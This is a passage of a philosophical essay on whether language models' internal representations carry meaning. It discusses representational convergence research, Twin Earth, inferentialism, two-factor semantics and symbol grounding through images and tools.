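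Two years later, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that larger models can appear more similar just because they are larger. When a layer has many units and researchers test it on few items, some measures give a high score even to unrelated activations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives 144 chances of a good match for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

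To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted similarity as real only if it exceeded what the shuffled data usually produced. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall structure of two spaces. With a nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More able language models were more similar to vision models in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. The researchers called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

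Their correction is now disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the fall in CKA can result from applying the correction to the best match among many layers, and concludes that convergence in overall structure is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the rival measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they cover a small part of the space or all of it. Agreement about neighbours has survived the criticism so far, but Laakso and Cottrell's method requires agreement about all the distances.

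*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models overwhelming but finds no consensus on what they are converging on. Models may become alike because they learn from much the same texts. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), related concepts formed clear clusters in three of four models, but true synonyms with dissimilar spellings did so in only one. "Doctor" and "hospital" are related in this way, while "doctor" and "physician" are synonyms. A functional-role theorist would expect synonyms to be closest, because speakers can draw nearly the same inferences from them. The result suggests that the similarities in most of these models came from words that often occur together.

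If shared texts explain much of the convergence between networks, the convergence is also a poor answer to the objection from holism. Models that have learned from the same texts are like speakers who share nearly all their beliefs, while the objection concerns speakers whose beliefs differ more widely.

### Geometry and role

Even a perfect match in distances would not show that two states have the same functional role, because a role includes what a state causes. Suppose someone rewires the output of network B so that it answers "green" to red samples and "red" to green ones. Its hidden activations and its correlation of 1 with network A stay the same, but the states for red and green have exchanged their effects.

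Two states can also have the same role in networks with different distances. Multiplying the activation of network A's first hidden unit by ten and dividing all the weights that lead out of it by ten leaves the network's answers exactly the same, but changes the distances from 3, 4 and 5 to 30, 4 and about 30.3. The correlation between the old and new distances is about 0.01. Braun and colleagues proved more generally in 2025 that similarity of internal representations can be completely unrelated to similarity of function.

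Fodor and Lepore made a related point about brains. A pattern in a small group of neurons might cause an animal to flee, but if the same neurons, with the same connections among themselves, belonged to a larger brain, the pattern might cause something else or nothing. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a similar concern about neuroscience studies that compare brains with neural networks by matching patterns of similarity. They argue that these studies may contradict one another because researchers draw incorrect conclusions about mechanisms.

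Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for the difference between geometry and function in 14 language models working on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models that gave different answers to a problem were slightly more similar in their middle layers than models that gave the same answer (0.951 against 0.906).

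These figures count against the idea that models with similar activations must reason alike, but they are less informative than they look. Usama and Chang found an average score of 0.864 between untrained models with random weights, so we can infer little about the effect of training from a score of 0.875. The models also had different vocabularies, which may explain some of the divergence in the later layers, where the models prepare the next word.

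*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what fixes content, probably one based on how models use their representations in tasks. A method called model stitching partly meets this need. Researchers use a simple layer to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then test how well the combination works. If it works well, the second network can use the first one's activations almost as it uses its own. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi showed in 2015 that this was possible for two vision networks trained on different collections of pictures, and that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

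Stitching tests what states do as well as how they are arranged, so it is better evidence of matching roles than a correlation of distances. But a good score on a whole task is possible despite a difference in a particular role. If Bill's network goes from "whale" to "fish" and Ann's goes from "whale" to "mammal", a network stitched from the two could do well on every question that isn't about whales.

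## Whether a role without reference is enough

Two speakers' words might refer to different things even if their internal states were linked in all the same ways. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for this with a thought experiment that has become the standard objection to the view that role alone determines content.

### Twin Earth

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its lakes and clouds contain a different compound, XYZ, in place of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. The inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call the liquid "water". In 1700 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish the two liquids. A speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth therefore had the same beliefs about what they called "water", drew the same inferences and did the same things with it. But according to Putnam, her word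 applied to H₂O and her double's to XYZ.

The example is famous from a paper of 1975. Matsui (2020), in *Inferentialism and Semantic Externalism*, shows that Putnam had already used it in March 1973, at a conference in Connecticut where he commented on Sellars's *Meaning as Functional Classification*. Putnam took Sellars to explain meaning by the rules that an individual speaker has absorbed, and he thought that such a theory relies on two assumptions:

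- What a speaker's words mean does not go beyond what the speaker believes and is disposed to do.
- The meaning of a word determines its *extension*, the things of which it is true.

Together these assumptions imply that two speakers with the same beliefs and dispositions have words with the same extensions. The speakers on the two planets share their beliefs and dispositions, but their words differ in extension. At least one assumption is therefore false, and Putnam rejected the first.

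Putnam also gave an example about trees. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still use both words because he relied on people who knew the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Suppose that the experts on Twin Earth call elms "beeches" and beeches "elms". Putnam's double then refers to beeches when he says "elm", although his mind is just like Putnam's.

### Sellars's promissory note

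Sellars agreed about the division of labour but denied that it counted against him, because he had always treated language as a social institution. He compared the meaning of a speaker's words to the legal significance of a person's actions, which does not depend on what that person believes. This answers the example of the elms well, because experts and non-experts share a public language, and a theory of its rules can include what the experts do.

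The answer doesn't work for "water", because in 1700 there were no experts to rely on. A functional-role theorist could reject Putnam's verdict and say that in 1700 the word applied to both liquids on both planets. Sellars instead said that words for substances have a "promissory note aspect". He did not explain this fully, but on Matsui's account, people who called a liquid "water" in 1700 were ready to let later discoveries correct them about its nature, and their word referred to whatever an ideal future chemistry would identify as water. On Earth that chemistry would allow the inference from "This is water" to "This is H₂O", and on Twin Earth the inference to "This is XYZ".

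No one ever has to complete the ideal chemistry. If everyone on Earth had died in 1701, their word "water" would still have referred to H₂O. For Matsui, the discovery that water is H₂O changed what "water" meant by giving speakers new inferences, but the word went on referring to the same liquid.

The account needs to explain, without mentioning reference, what it is to use "water" as a word for a substance. Matsui suggests that a speaker who uses the word this way is committed to inferring that if one sample is water and another has a different structure, the second is not water, even if nobody can perceive the difference. A speaker could have accepted this inference in 1700 without knowing water's structure.

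One problem with the account is that it depends on an ideal end of scientific inquiry, a notion that Brandom finds very hard to make sense of. Another is that it depends a good deal on facts about the speakers' surroundings. Speakers on both planets are committed to the same inference about structure, so the inference cannot explain why one community's chemistry would arrive at H₂O and the other's at XYZ. Their chemistry would differ because they have different liquids in their lakes. Sellars can accept this because his roles include language-entry transitions, which begin with things outside the speaker, but the explanation is not available to a theorist who counts only links among a speaker's internal states.

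### Two factors

Block's *two-factor theory*, in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), treats an expression's role inside the head as only one of two factors in its meaning. Block calls this factor *narrow meaning*. The other factor connects the expression with things in the world, perhaps by the causal relations between them. The speakers on the two planets share the first factor and differ in the second.

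Block keeps narrow meaning because it helps explain what people do. He imagines that his trousers are on fire and he is standing beside a swimming pool. He jumps in because he thinks water puts out fires. His double on Twin Earth does the same. Block lands in H₂O and his double in XYZ, but it would be strange to explain the two jumps differently. The same applies to thoughts about oneself. If Ann and Bill each think "I am in danger of being run over", each will leap aside, although one thought is about Ann and the other about Bill.

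The two factors have to fit together, and Block argues that the internal role determines how reference works. In an example he takes from Kripke, Moses was a fig merchant who did none of the things in the Bible but spread stories about himself. People who hear this tend to say that Moses would not have done those things, rather than that he never existed. They evidently use the name for a person with the right causal connection to it, whether or not he fits the description. Block counts this readiness to apply the name as part of the name's role. Narrow meaning therefore gives a function from surroundings to reference. For "water", the function gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

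Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", because Block removed meaning's relation to the world and assumed that what remained was still a kind of meaning. Taking colour away from redness does not leave colourless redness. Block replied that he didn't mind if people called the internal factor a determinant of meaning instead. That is a reasonable reply, but the narrow meaning that Block shares with his double is not about H₂O or XYZ, so it is not yet content in the sense of what an expression is about. Block also had no test for when two internal roles are the same, and he called this the crucial question for his theory.

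### Longer arms

Harman used only one factor, the role itself, but he let it extend beyond the body to the things people perceive and act on. Block calls such roles "long-armed". On Harman's theory, "water" has different roles for the speakers on the two planets, because one role extends to H₂O and the other to XYZ.

Block objects with the case of a traveller who flies from Earth to Twin Earth, lands in a lake of XYZ and radios home "Surrounded by water". The traveller's perception and action there involve XYZ, so the message seems to be true. Putnam would call it false, and Harman agreed with him. Harman therefore counted only the word's role in a normal context, where it involves the substance the traveller normally refers to. For the elms, he included the word's role in experts' minds. Block asks what Harman would do about someone who learns the name "Aristotle" by overhearing a conversation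 and gets most of the facts wrong. The name's role would have to include a chain of speakers going back to a man who died more than two thousand years ago.

Block argues that by then Harman has rebuilt a theory of reference inside the role, and that their dispute is only about words. Block is right that the theories come close to each other. But if Harman defines the normal context as the one with the substance that the speaker normally refers to, he cannot use it to explain reference. Dretske had the same problem when he tried to describe the conditions in which a speaker cannot be mistaken. On a long-armed theory, researchers can also learn less from activations, because part of each state's role lies outside the system.

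### The octopus

The same dispute arises about systems that learn only from text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that can define its symbols only by other symbols to a person learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts how Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated his problem for language models in 2020. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

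Their example is an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words as they do. It can use the word "coconut" in all the right sentences, but this wouldn't help it pick out a coconut from several objects. It couldn't work out the answer from related words, because it has never had access to what those words refer to either.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" and "wit" have meanings but no obvious referents. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though none exists, and "perpetual motion machine", though none could exist. Even "postage stamp" depends less on its referents than one might expect. Stamps could be microscopic, larger than a house, or made of scent by intelligent ants. People would recognise all of these as stamps if someone paid for them and attached them to letters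 for delivery. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference is one optional part of a word's conceptual role. On their view, the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, much as people who did not know that water is H₂O lacked part of the role of "water".

These examples refute the claim that every meaningful expression needs a referent, but they do not show that a speaker could understand a language without connecting any of its words to the world. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" because they know about aphids and accordions and have seen accordions or pictures of them. The octopus has no such knowledge or experience to connect with any word.

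Putnam's elm example suggests a different reply. He could not pick out an elm either, but he could refer to elms by relying on other people. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes an argument by Steffen Koch that language models can borrow reference in a similar way. The people who wrote the training text used "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle, and a model that learns the name from them may inherit its reference, as students do from books. Koch applies the argument to proper names and some other terms. If he is right, the octopus can refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one, just as we can refer to Aristotle although nobody alive could recognise him.

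A two-factor theorist could combine the replies by saying that a model gets narrow meaning from text and borrows reference from the people who wrote it. Block's own theory does not imply this, because he was willing to accept an account that covered only human meaning.

### Inferentialism without perception

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, take a more radical view. They argue that language models do not represent the world at all, and that Brandom's theory suits them for that reason, since it doesn't start from reference. Brandom distinguishes three versions of inferentialism:

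- *Weak inferentialism*: an expression must take part in inferences to have content, but content may also need something else.
- *Strong inferentialism*: inference is enough for content, as long as it includes the circumstances in which speakers properly apply a word and the consequences of applying it. Those circumstances can include what speakers perceive.
- *Hyper-inferentialism*: links among expressions are enough, without any contribution from perception.

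Brandom holds the strong version and rejects hyper-inferentialism. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that a model trained only on text may fit hyper-inferentialism but not the strong version, while a multimodal model, which also takes inputs such as images, could fit the strong one. They say this difference does not affect their argument, but it matters a lot for colour words, because hyper-inferentialism leaves out the entry transitions that help separate "red" from "green".

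Arai and Tsugawa support their claim that models do not represent the world with an example. If someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-coloured" everywhere in the training text, the model would probably come to treat apples as rainbow-coloured. But a child would also believe this if everyone said it, at least until the child saw an apple. Seeing an apple is an entry transition that can correct what other people say, and a text-only model has no such transition. The example therefore shows that the model depends on its sources, not that it represents nothing.

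They also propose that truth, for a model, consists in agreement reached through its exchanges with people, including their feedback during training. This has the same problem as Crispin Wright's view that a community cannot be wrong. If the people giving feedback rewarded "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the sentence would count as true. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge other difficulties, including that Brandom's theory concerns separate sentences while a model works with continuous numbers.

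### Søgaard's map of positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate by two kinds of semantics. *Inferential semantics* concerns relations between pieces of text, and *referential semantics* concerns relations between text and the world. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | What reference comes from |
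|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | |
| 2 | yes | no | |
| 3 | yes | yes | internal states that match the structure of the world |
| 4 | yes | yes | chains of communication with people |
| 5 | yes | only in chatbots | feedback from people in conversation |
| 6 (Søgaard) | yes | yes | both internal states and outside causes |

Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, places Bender and Koller in the first position, Piantadosi and Hill in the second and Koch in the fourth. His own earlier work belongs to the third, although he reports that he then still thought it was crucial to learn words by having someone point at things.

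Against the first position, Søgaard argues that a model could do without inferential semantics only if it had memorised all its inferences. Most models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, and they also succeed on text outside it. So they need another way to predict the next word. A model that has learned that cars are vehicles, for example, can infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle. This is a strong argument, and Søgaard suspects that most defenders of the first position would accept the second if pressed.

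Søgaard bases his argument for referential semantics on translation. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by comparing how models arrange the words of two languages, without giving the program any translations. Søgaard claims that this would be impossible if models had learned only inferential semantics. That doesn't follow, because a functional-role theorist who ignores reference would also expect the arrangements to match if words like "rot" and "red" play similar roles in German and English. The dictionaries do help such a theorist explain how roles alone could distinguish "red" from "green". In a vocabulary of four words, only perception could do this, but whole vocabularies seem to be irregular enough for a program to tell which word is which.

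Søgaard has better evidence from images. Language models and vision models are similar enough that a simple mapping can connect words to pictures. He calls this *weak* referential semantics, because it connects words with a representation of the world. *Strong* referential semantics would connect them with the world itself, and he claims support mainly for the weak kind. Twin Earth shows that the gap between the two is large, because photographs of XYZ look exactly like photographs of H₂O, and the word "water" would match both equally well.

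Søgaard therefore relies on internal structure for colours and on chains of communication for proper names. But he denies that the chains are enough on their own, because almost any trained network would then understand language. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same connection to human writers as one that could translate novels.

Søgaard rejects the fifth position with a thought experiment about copies. Suppose a model works so well in conversation that training it on human feedback changes none of its weights. The original and the chatbot are then identical, yet on that position only the chatbot refers to anything. If people copy both models many times, some of the copies will refer and others won't, depending on which model they came from. Søgaard finds this absurd. Putnam would find it less so, since speakers on Earth and Twin Earth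 are also alike inside but differ in reference because of their surroundings and history. Søgaard's own position has a similar consequence for names, if chains of communication fix what they refer to. The thought experiment is more convincing as an argument that such small differences in history should not decide whether a system understands anything at all.

### Images and tools

A multimodal model can respond to a photograph of an orange pencil with "This is orange". A model that operates other software can write "I will now delete the file" and then delete it. These steps look like Sellars's language-entry and language-exit transitions, and they give a model some of the connection to the world that Harman required.

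*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that the entry steps can develop through ordinary training. It traces how small models form internal connections between words and a simulated environment, and finds similar trends with real images and dialogue. It concludes that grounding can emerge in multimodal models with a suitable architecture.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) denies that images would ground a model's words. It argues that an image becomes another piece of encoded data once it enters the model, so the model never gets outside its own representations. It says the same of future robots that combine vision, language and movement, as long as they represent the world without experiencing it. But human eyes also turn light into nerve signals, and people still see pencils. The argument therefore depends on the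 claim about experience. That claim may be true, but neither Sellars nor Harman made experience a condition of having a role.

The same paper cites a more specific failure, which Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and Sean Trott reported in 2024. They found that multimodal models respond to some features of pictures as people do, but respond differently to what an object can be used for and how it is oriented. This is good evidence that the words involved had only part of their human role in the models tested. Newer models might do better, but no test result could answer the objection about experience.

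A correct response to one request is weak evidence of a transition. Havlík imagines a program that receives the words "red circle on the sea" and chooses from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. It can produce the right picture just by matching the words to a list of options that allows 27 combinations. A system that can draw red circles on many kinds of sea, none of them prepared in advance, is a better candidate for having made the transition.

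Images also bring back the problem of Block's traveller. Suppose engineers train a multimodal model on text and photographs from Earth, send it to Twin Earth and point its camera at a lake. It reports "This is water". The report is false if "water" gets its reference from the people who wrote the training text, but true if the reference comes from what is now in front of the camera. The model's activations are the same either way, so examining them could not show which account is right.

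The likeness to human action is also incomplete. In 2022 Piantadosi and Hill wrote that even multimodal models could not simulate how their own behaviour would affect their surroundings, and did not know the goals and desires behind people's use of words. Models that use tools now receive the results of their actions, such as an error message from a failed program, but often only as more text. A person who picks up a pencil sees and feels it, while a model that sends an instruction to a machine may have only the machine's report that it succeeded. Brandom would also require the model to take on commitments, which no model does, according to *Asymmetric Communication*.

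How much images and tools add therefore varies from word to word. A model that opens, edits and deletes files acts on the things "file" refers to. A model that processes images can connect "orange" with photographs, but it needs a camera to connect the word with the pencil in someone's hand. A model without a body has never lifted anything, so it has to learn "heavy" from pictures of people struggling with boxes and from many sentences about weight.
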